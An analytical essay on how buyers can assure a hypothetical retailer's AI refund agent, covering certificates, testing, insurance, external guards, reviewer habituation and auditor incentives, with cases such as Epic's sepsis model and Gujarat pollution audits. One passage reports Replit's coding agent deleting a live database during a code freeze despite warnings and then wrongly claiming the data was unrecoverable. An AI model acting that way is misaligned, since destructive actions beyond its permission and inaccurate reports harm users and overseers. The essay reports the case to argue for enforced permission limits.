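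Regulators can act where customers have no practical way to sue. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. It had built the tool to classify academic writing, and the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. The commission's final order, in August 2025, imposed no fine, but it bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires the company to notify customers and report on its compliance.

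The Workado case also shows a weakness in judging by results. People use a detector because they don't know who wrote the text, so they rarely find out when it is wrong. Years of use might not have revealed the gap between 98% and 53%, which emerged once somebody ran a test with known answers.

### How insurers price the risk

An insurer starts with the loss it expects. The vendor's earlier test had six wrongful refunds in 3,000 conversations, which suggests 600 a month, or $30,000 at $50 each. The test is also consistent with a loss almost twice as large, so an insurer would either charge extra for the uncertainty or, more likely, cover only losses above an agreed level.

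As claims come in, the insurer has to decide how much weight to give a customer's own record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, demonstrates the standard method on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate, where *Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the mileage in one city. *K* is large when each city's record is noisy and small when the cities' true crash rates differ widely. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles, against an average of 5.59. Its *Z* was 0.455, so its estimated rate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or about 4.37. These figures imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, which is how far the cars must drive in a city before its own record counts for half of the estimate.

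Risk is much harder to price in new places. For a hypothetical launch in Miami, Jang estimates 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold range. The central estimate also looks too low, since even Phoenix had more than four times that rate. The forecast apparently omits the effect of the software version that did most of the driving. Jang notes that every software release changes the insured risk abruptly, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly.

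An insurer of refund agents can't rely as much on average losses, because there is hardly any record of them yet. It also has to worry about all its customers claiming at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $2 million to a faulty update. If the faults are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $20 million. If all the agents run on one language model and a single update breaks them together, it faces a 1% chance a year of owing $2 billion. The expected loss is the same, but many insurers couldn't survive a $2 billion payout.

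This helps explain why insurers moved in opposite directions. In 2025 specialist firms such as Armilla and AIUC began selling AI cover. That November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. The standard-form exclusions followed in January 2026.

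The specialists argue that insurance will improve testing because an insurer that relies on a bad test must pay the resulting claims. Car insurance is an encouraging precedent because insurers fund IIHS's crash research, including the Waymo study. But car insurers had decades of claims to show which features mattered, while AI insurers don't yet know which tests predict losses. It is also cheaper for them to exclude a risk or cap the payout than to learn to measure it. And an insurer that covers wrongful refunds has no financial reason to test for wrongful refusals.

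### The first users pay for the lesson

The main objection to judging by results in use is that bad results harm people. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a critic who compares driverless cars with cancer drug trials, where a company can't escape the rules after a death by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Unlike trial patients, pedestrians haven't agreed to take part.

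Waymo replies that waiting also leads to deaths. It cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument works only if the cars are at least slightly safer when they launch, and Kalra and Paddock showed how hard this is to prove beforehand. Waymo itself uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, then uses crash data to check whether that process worked.

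Staged release limits how many people a fault affects before it is found. Waymo begins with closed-course trials and then expands in phases on public roads. If the refund agent mishandles 2% of requests, a first batch of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one mistake and will include two on average. Staging is much less effective against rare faults. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 1,000, so most such faults will reach the full customer base.

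The incident reporting that the public depends on is still crude. Before calculating anything, Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and read the descriptions by hand. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. The researchers want every company to report its mileage by month and place, and Waymo supports better reporting.

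Somebody must also have the power to act on the reports. Waymo needed a permit from California to operate there, so the state could bar it from freeways before anyone was hurt in a construction zone. No agency issues permits for refund agents, so the retailer would need a contract that lets it see every incident, suspend the agent for one kind of request, and make the vendor pay for what went wrong. If the retailer keeps the records, it can also find the customers the agent wrongly refused and refund them.

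## The case for relying on the AI less

Certificates, tests, safety cases and live results are mostly ways to find out whether an AI behaves well. Engineers who design aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems doubt that anyone can know this with much confidence. They would design the rest of the system to stay safe even when the AI is wrong.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the approach of relying less on the AI the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers seek confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. They think both have merit and that many systems need some of each.

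### Why testing runs out

If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Catastrophic failures in airliners must occur less than once per billion flying hours. To support such a claim by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about a billion failure-free hours, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century.

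Regulators certify airliners anyway, and the safety record supports them, because engineers also study the design. They work out what could go wrong, what each critical part must do to prevent it, and whether the finished software does exactly that. Suppose this work leaves them 95% confident that the software has no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *n* hours of testing without failure then make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. A manufacturer could feasibly test for 10,000 hours and have good reason to expect 100,000 failure-free hours from the few aircraft that fly in the first year. That year's record then helps to justify confidence in the next year's flights.

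Engineers have no such head start with an AI model. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights that training adjusted until the outputs were good enough, and nobody can read them to confirm that the agent will never pay the wrong person. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged in their 2025 revision that this falls well short of the understanding assurance requires.

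Fixing faults as they appear may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which two systems each fail once in a million uses. The first has 100 faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses. After a billion uses, which would take the refund agent 274 years, the first system's engineers have seen all the faults and can fix them. The second system has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, its engineers have seen only 1% of them, and fixing those leaves the failure rate almost unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system, though they don't measure this.

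Bloomfield and Rushby accept that properly randomised testing may be enough where the risks are modest, so the retailer can rely on tests for ordinary mistakes such as a wrongful $50 refund. It can't rely on them for the day when the agent approves everything and pays out $2 million. By the rule of three, showing that such days come less than once in ten years would take 30 years of operation without one.

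### Guards for the refund agent

A guard is a separate component that checks what the AI is about to do, or has just done, and steps in if the check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay inside a permitted block of airspace. An AI flies the drone, but if conventional navigation software detects that it is leaving the block, a conventional guidance system takes over. The operator can then claim with high confidence that the drone stays inside, without knowing much about the AI.

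The retailer could ask for three guards. Suppose genuine refunds normally total about $300,000 a day.

| Guard | What the vendor can claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A $200 limit per refund and a $400,000 daily cap, both in the payment software | At most $400,000 leaves in a day, whatever the model writes | Whether any particular refund is right |
| A ledger that holds each refund for 24 hours before the money moves | Staff can cancel a wrong refund at no loss if they notice it within a day | Whether anybody notices |
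| An employee's approval for every refund above $100 | The agent can't pay more than $100 on its own decision | Whether the employee really checks |

The first claim depends on a few lines of ordinary code, which an engineer can read in full and test at the boundary. A new model version doesn't affect that code. If an updated model approved every refund at the limit, it would reach the cap after 2,000 refunds, and the ledger would give staff a day to cancel them.

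The ledger also makes a refund partly reversible by delaying it. Hsu and colleagues classify a trade within a cancellation window the same way, unlike an ordinary payment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar delay for coding agents, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents detected and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user to reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as without the delay (99%) and interrupted the user less. But a delay on payments can't recall a customer's address that the agent has sent to a stranger.

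It is sometimes worth changing the job so that a simple guard becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own track instead of among traffic. The retailer could similarly hold refunds for returned goods until the warehouse has scanned the parcel, a condition that ordinary code can check. Honest customers would wait a few days longer for their money.

Guards work best in layers, an approach called defence in depth. A nuclear plant usually has a control system that runs it efficiently, a limitation system that keeps it within safe bounds while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system that stops it if necessary. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee that the plant meets its safety target, but the limitation system is still useful because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive. At the retailer, software could track the hourly refund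 total and pass requests to employees when the total rises well above normal, so that the agent rarely reaches the cap.

Bloomfield and Rushby put little trust in guardrails inside the language model, because these rely on the same reading of the customer's message as the rest of the model. They worry that companies will be tempted to drop the outside checks as models improve.

### An instruction is not a permission limit

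Writing "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions would be much easier and would usually work, but the agent might not always obey. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

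The warnings were only text for the model to take into account. The agent could still reach the live data because the app used one database for both development and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, and The Stack points to a rollback feature in Replit's quick-start documentation. Since the agent was wrong about recovery, its explanation that it had "panicked" doesn't deserve much weight either.

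Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The company responded by changing what the agent is allowed to do. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent "is not able to modify the production database" and sees live data only through a read-only copy. Publishing the app can still change the live database's structure, but Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

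Others have had experiences like Lemkin's. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and unfollowed instructions contributed to 56 of them. In 28 of those 56, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text during a long session, so even a model that followed every instruction in that text would have missed it. Public reports show that this happens in several ways, but they can't show how often.

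A buyer can check for this problem by assuming that the agent ignores every instruction and listing what it could still do. If the $200 limit exists only in the instructions, the retailer's list will include a $5,000 refund.

### A ceiling for a whole platform

The refund vendor may host agents for several hundred retailers, each with its own settings. Large companies also have many agents internally. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on a single platform. Preparing an Agent Reliability Profile for every agent would be a lot of work, and one fault in the platform could affect all the agents without appearing in any of their Profiles.

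Their draft therefore proposes a separate Platform Baseline Profile, which would certify an upper limit on what any agent on the platform can do. The platform would have to enforce a maximum level of autonomy, keep each session away from data it isn't authorised to see, keep a permanent record of each session's permissions, and make forbidden kinds of action "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". For the refund vendor, the claim might be that no hosted agent can pay any card except the one that paid for the order, or read another retailer's customer records.

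One counterexample from any agent would disprove the claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, so Hsu and colleagues base the assurance on the design of the platform's control software. This is the dependability argument again, and it works here because engineers can understand that software. An independent assessor could examine it once for every retailer, though each retailer's own settings would still need checking.

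The ceiling covers only containment, so an agent could stay below it and still get half its refunds wrong. It also concentrates risk, since a defect in the platform would void every agent's Profile at once. Hsu and colleagues say that nobody yet has a settled method for testing such a claim by attacking large numbers of hosted agents.

### Mistakes that guards can't recognise

A guard can only stop an action that it can recognise as wrong. This is difficult in driverless cars. Ordinary code can check that a planned path avoids every object on a list, but the list comes from an AI that interprets the sensors. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking her bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard using the same information would have had the same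 problem. Simple emergency braking depends less on AI, but it is abrupt and doesn't cover every kind of crash.

The refund agent is easier to guard in some respects, because the retailer already records amounts, card numbers and parcel scans. But if a customer writes that a vase arrived broken, no record shows whether that's true. If ordinary code could recognise every wrong refund, the retailer could probably use it instead of the agent. Guards therefore suit failures that are easy to define, and the retailer still needs to test how well the agent judges everything else.

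All three guards in the table also act on payments, so they do nothing about wrongful refusals. The retailer could add a rule that an employee must approve any refusal by the agent if the warehouse has scanned the parcel and the order is within the returns period.

### When reviewers approve by habit

Many of these designs leave the difficult cases to a person, as does official advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for AI in industrial control systems. The NSA's summary recommends a human in the loop for critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms to limit the damage from failures. However, people who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it.

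*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 software developers who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of reviews to the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

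Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because the people who approved more changes also tended to comment less. But comments often point out problems, so better code would produce the same pattern, and the study didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes, so they weren't simply approving everything. The study provides stronger evidence that scrutiny changes with experience than that it becomes inadequate.

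The retailer can measure its own reviewers more directly. Hsu and colleagues suggest adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, using software to block them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If an employee catches all 60 planted errors, the retailer can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than 5% of errors like those.

Sending reviewers more cases can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that safety peaks when the system escalates only some actions. This result comes from a model, not from observing people. As an example, suppose 100 of the retailer's 10,000 daily requests would get a wrong answer. If employees review all 10,000 and catch 30% of the mistakes, they stop 30. If they review only the riskiest 1,000, which contain 60 of the mistakes, and catch 80% of those, they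 stop 48.

### What restriction costs

Review also costs money. If 500 refunds a day exceed $100 and each takes two minutes to check, the checks take almost 17 hours of work a day, or about $330 at $20 an hour. They would save the retailer more than they cost if they stopped three wrongful refunds of $150 each day. If they stopped only one a week, the retailer would do better to raise the threshold.

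Guards that block legitimate work create a further risk, because people turn them off. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that confined an agent to certain files but also stopped it from running ordinary tests and builds. The software repeatedly offered to run the blocked commands without the sandbox, and users eventually disabled the sandbox altogether.

The retailer's daily cap could cause similar trouble after Christmas, when genuine refunds might easily exceed $400,000. Customers would have to wait, and staff would be tempted to remove the cap for the season. It would be safer to set a higher cap for those weeks in advance and make sure the agent can't change it.

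## Do certificates track conduct, and does it matter who pays?

People who favour certifying the organisation assume that careful vendors are more likely to hold certificates and that auditors report what they find. People who would rather test the agent, or judge it by results, doubt both assumptions because the vendor decides whether to apply, and chooses and pays the auditor. A careless vendor might seek a certificate because it is easy to get. An auditor might pass a vendor that should fail, for fear of losing the client.

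ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to settle whether certificates track conduct or whether it matters who pays for them. Better evidence comes from website privacy seals, audits of hiring software and pollution inspections in India.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s TRUSTe sold the best-known privacy seal on the web. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for it and typically showed it on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with the seal treated visitors better than sites without it.

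He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software gave each web form a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman treated a site as untrustworthy if it failed SiteAdvisor's tests. He then compared about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine:

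| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

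For TRUSTe, the first figure was 0.17% and the second 0.38%. A customer who knew this would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the worse candidates are the ones who come forward.

TRUSTe's members may have run more complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with web forms or downloads. The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant.

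Benjamin Edelman blames TRUSTe's easy standards for its certification of untrustworthy sites. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves, and it earned a fee only when it certified one. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Sites kept renewing, probably because enough customers still believed in the seal.

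In response to an early version of Edelman's study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict Edelman, because a site can make small improvements to get the seal and still behave worse than the average site that never applied.

TRUSTe's objection to being measured by SiteAdvisor's tests is stronger, because its website seal had no rules about spyware and a site could follow every rule and still fail those tests. Customers were unlikely to know that, just as a retailer might not realise that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't cover how well an agent handles refunds. TRUSTe also acknowledged that it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". Two of the four bad sites Edelman had named had left the programme by the time of the reply,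 and a commenter writing on TRUSTe's behalf credited him with pointing them out.

BBBOnLine charged similar fees but checked applicants more strictly, requiring a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Edelman thinks its seal had some positive value, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If its members had been no better than other sites, about seven of the 287 would have failed, and there would have been roughly a 7% chance of seeing three or fewer failures. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate suggests that BBBOnLine members were worse than other sites, though that could also be chance. The stricter checks also slowed BBBOnLine's growth. It had a backlog of applicants, listed only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

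TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse over time. None of its 61 members in July 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the table covers only members among the most popular sites.) The trend is rough because Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour, but it fits his explanation that respectable early members gave the seal a good name and worse sites then made use of it.

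The same could happen to AI certificates. Early holders of ISO/IEC 42001 include Anthropic, AWS and Microsoft, and a study of those companies would be weak evidence about vendors that qualify much later.

Certificates don't always attract the wrong applicants. In the OHSAS 18001 study, workplaces that sought certification were already safer than comparable ones. My best guess is that the two results differ because certification takes more work for a factory, which has to change what people do on the shop floor, than it did for a website, which mostly had to write a privacy policy.

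### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose among job candidates unless the tools have been audited for bias. Employers must get a new audit every year from an independent auditor, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

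The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

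For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. The employer judges whether its tool is covered, so nobody outside the other 373 companies can tell whether they broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

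Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a reason not to publish, since a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue. The public record can therefore be misleading even if every auditor is honest.

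A refund vendor could do the same thing by commissioning three assessments and showing the retailer the best one. The retailer should ask for a list of every assessment the vendor has started in the past two years, including any it abandoned.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 by 11 auditors. Unfavorable results were being published more often by then, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The audits varied widely in quality. Some auditors lacked enough real data and used invented applicants instead, which the law allows in that case. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, and random scores will show little bias on average whatever the real tool does.

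Missing data was a bigger problem than fake data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of all white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.8. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the true ratio would be 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like this one. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% still could.

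One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have withheld the audits that their tools failed, and the published audits don't show which.

The city's own checks were weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who examines how government agencies perform. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff rang the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

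Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations include doubts about auditors' independence, data and methods. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to most of the recommendations, including better reviews of the bias audits, but declined to investigate all 17 or to set up a process for finding other potential violations without waiting for complaints.

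Nobody has established how many of those 17 potential violations are real. The 32 companies were the ones that had published something, so even a perfect review of them would have missed the employers that wrongly decided they were exempt.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents, and it brings in audit firms to sign them. In a March Substack post titled *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers. The anonymous writer claims to work for one of those customers and says that several others helped with the research.

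The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence, and that the audit firms then signed them. The post says this produced identical reports for all clients, and cites audit reports that Delve allegedly exposed through a public spreadsheet. It also says that more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months went to the same two audit firms.

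Other claims come from the writer's own experience as a customer. Delve's platform supposedly offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, which customers only had to accept. The writer says their company's trust page was complete before anyone had done any work, and that it listed a penetration test and data-recovery exercises the company never carried out. The writer also admits that colleagues adopted Delve's standard policies knowing they were inaccurate, because they had no time to rewrite them. This admission embarrasses the writer too, which makes the account a little more believable, and it suggests that some customers wanted the report much more than the security.

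By deepdelver's own account, Delve denied the accusations and blamed jealous competitors when customers asked. The post is one side of a dispute, and its accusations are not findings by a court, a regulator or the accountants' profession.

Similar reports don't by themselves prove fraud. Small software companies that use the same cloud services and the same compliance platform will have similar controls, and an honest auditor may describe them in the same words. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in several employers' hiring audits, and one innocent explanation is that New York lets employers who use the same tool pool their data. A conclusion written before the auditor saw any evidence would be much harder to explain innocently. SOC 2 auditors have to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions, so their dated working papers would be the best evidence either way.

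Two of Delve's customers, LiteLLM and Context AI, have had security incidents, and Delve has parted ways with Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed it. Neither fact shows that the reports were false. An investor can drop a company because of the publicity alone, and companies with honest SOC 2 reports also get hacked. The auditor tests a sample of controls over a past period, so an attacker needs only one weakness that the sample missed or that nobody had covered.

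Suppose that 5% of honestly audited companies have a breach each year. Among 300 customers, that would mean about 15 breaches even if every audit were sound. Now suppose that a false report doubles the risk to 10%, and that one report in ten is false. After a breach, the chance that the company's report was false is:

(0.1 × 0.10) / (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 18%

So the breach is a reason to re-examine the report, but the report would still probably be genuine. Likewise, a year without a breach is only weak evidence that a report is genuine. To learn something from incidents, a researcher would have to compare the incident rate among all of Delve's customers with the rate among similar companies that used other auditors.

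In the post, the writer describes having doubts because the process was so easy. But Delve's staff kept naming well-known customers, and the writer's company decided that a product good enough for them must be fine. Those customers may have reasoned the same way, and so may buyers of any certificate.

### What happened when the auditors' pay changed

None of these cases isolates the effect of who pays, but an experiment reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) comes much closer.

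Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Factories chose and paid their auditors, and almost nobody checked the readings, although auditors had to requalify every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

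Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 factories to a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
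- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the study, the engineers secretly re-measured pollution at a sample of these factories too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual levels.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The engineers found 59% of readings above the limit, while the auditors reported 7%.

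The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

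That pattern probably arose because honest reports gave the worst polluters reason to fear the regulator but made little difference to the rest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against factories polluting at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its actions against those only slightly above it.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced most of them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The results don't show that central payment alone caused the improvement, since an auditor who gets a fixed fee and is never rechecked could keep the money without doing the audit.

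### Could this work for AI products?

The Gujarat engineers could recheck a reading because two people can measure pollution with the same equipment. A test of the refund agent can be rechecked in a similar way. If an assessor reports six wrongful refunds in 3,000 conversations, a second assessor can run the same version on a fresh sample and see whether the results agree. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is harder to recheck because it depends partly on whether a risk assessment was thorough enough, and two honest auditors could disagree about that. A second auditor could still check whether the release records exist.

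Even infrequent rechecks can be useful. Suppose an assessor has 20 clients and falsifies 29% of its reports, the figure from Gujarat. If somebody rechecks four reports at random, the chance of catching at least one false report is about 75%, since 1 − 0.71⁴ ≈ 0.75. But the assessor has to lose something when it is caught. New York's department could act on bad audits but rarely did.

Certifiers can reasonably point out that clients pay for audits almost everywhere, including audits of company accounts. Duflo and colleagues couldn't name a market where someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. Client-paid certification was also associated with fewer injuries in the OHSAS 18001 study, so it can't be worthless in general. A large certifier has a reputation to protect and earns little from any one dishonest client. Duflo and colleagues agree that markets with a few large auditors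 give better incentives, but they cite recent American financial history as evidence that these incentives aren't enough without oversight.

Certifiers also have to follow the independence rules in ISO/IEC 42006, which address some conflicts of interest. Gujarat's rules did too, but auditors there still misreported more than a quarter of the readings. The experiment suggests that the retailer should care more about whether anyone repeats a certifier's work than about how many such rules the certifier follows.

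No regulator is likely to assign assessors to refund agents, but the buyers could do it themselves. If a proper test costs $20,000 and 40 retailers use the same vendor, each could pay $500 into a fund that picks the assessor and sets aside some of the money for rechecks. The vendor would have to give the assessor access but couldn't replace it after a bad result. However, a forty-first retailer could read the report without paying. An insurer would have less trouble with this, because it could choose the assessor for every vendor it covers and recover the cost through premiums.

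Until somebody sets this up, the retailer can ask the assessor who signed the vendor's certificate three questions. Who chose you, and what did they pay? How many applicants did you turn down last year? Has anyone outside your firm repeated one of your audits, and did they get the same answer? TRUSTe could at least give a figure for the applicants it turned down. A low price deserves a follow-up question, because an assessor that charges less than the work costs may not be doing all of it.

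## Do tests before release predict performance in use?

A tester who finds 40 errors in 2,000 requests to the refund agent expects about 200 errors a day in live use, while someone who would judge the agent by results expects the live figure to be different and wants to wait for it. Whether tests predict live performance also matters to supporters of safety cases, because the evidence for the claim about honest requests in the refund agent's safety case is 3,000 test conversations.

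Few AI vendors publish both test results and results in use for the same product. Evidence is easier to find in medicine, because hospitals record what happened to each patient and researchers can compare those records with a product's test scores after its release.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection. It damages organs and often kills, and doctors need to treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

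Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis.

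Epic's arithmetic was correct, but it defined sepsis differently from the researchers. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted whatever hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by using signs that a doctor was already treating the patient. Singh's team used a definition closer to Medicare's and gave no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

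A refund vendor could easily do the same thing if it tested a fraud detector on last year's records and one of the inputs was whether an employee had frozen the customer's account. Employees freeze accounts when they already suspect fraud, so the detector would do very well on the old records. It would be little use on a new request that no employee had reviewed yet.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version in live use across 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, while the first version ran silently alongside. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues,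 2026) evaluated the second version without local tuning at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston.

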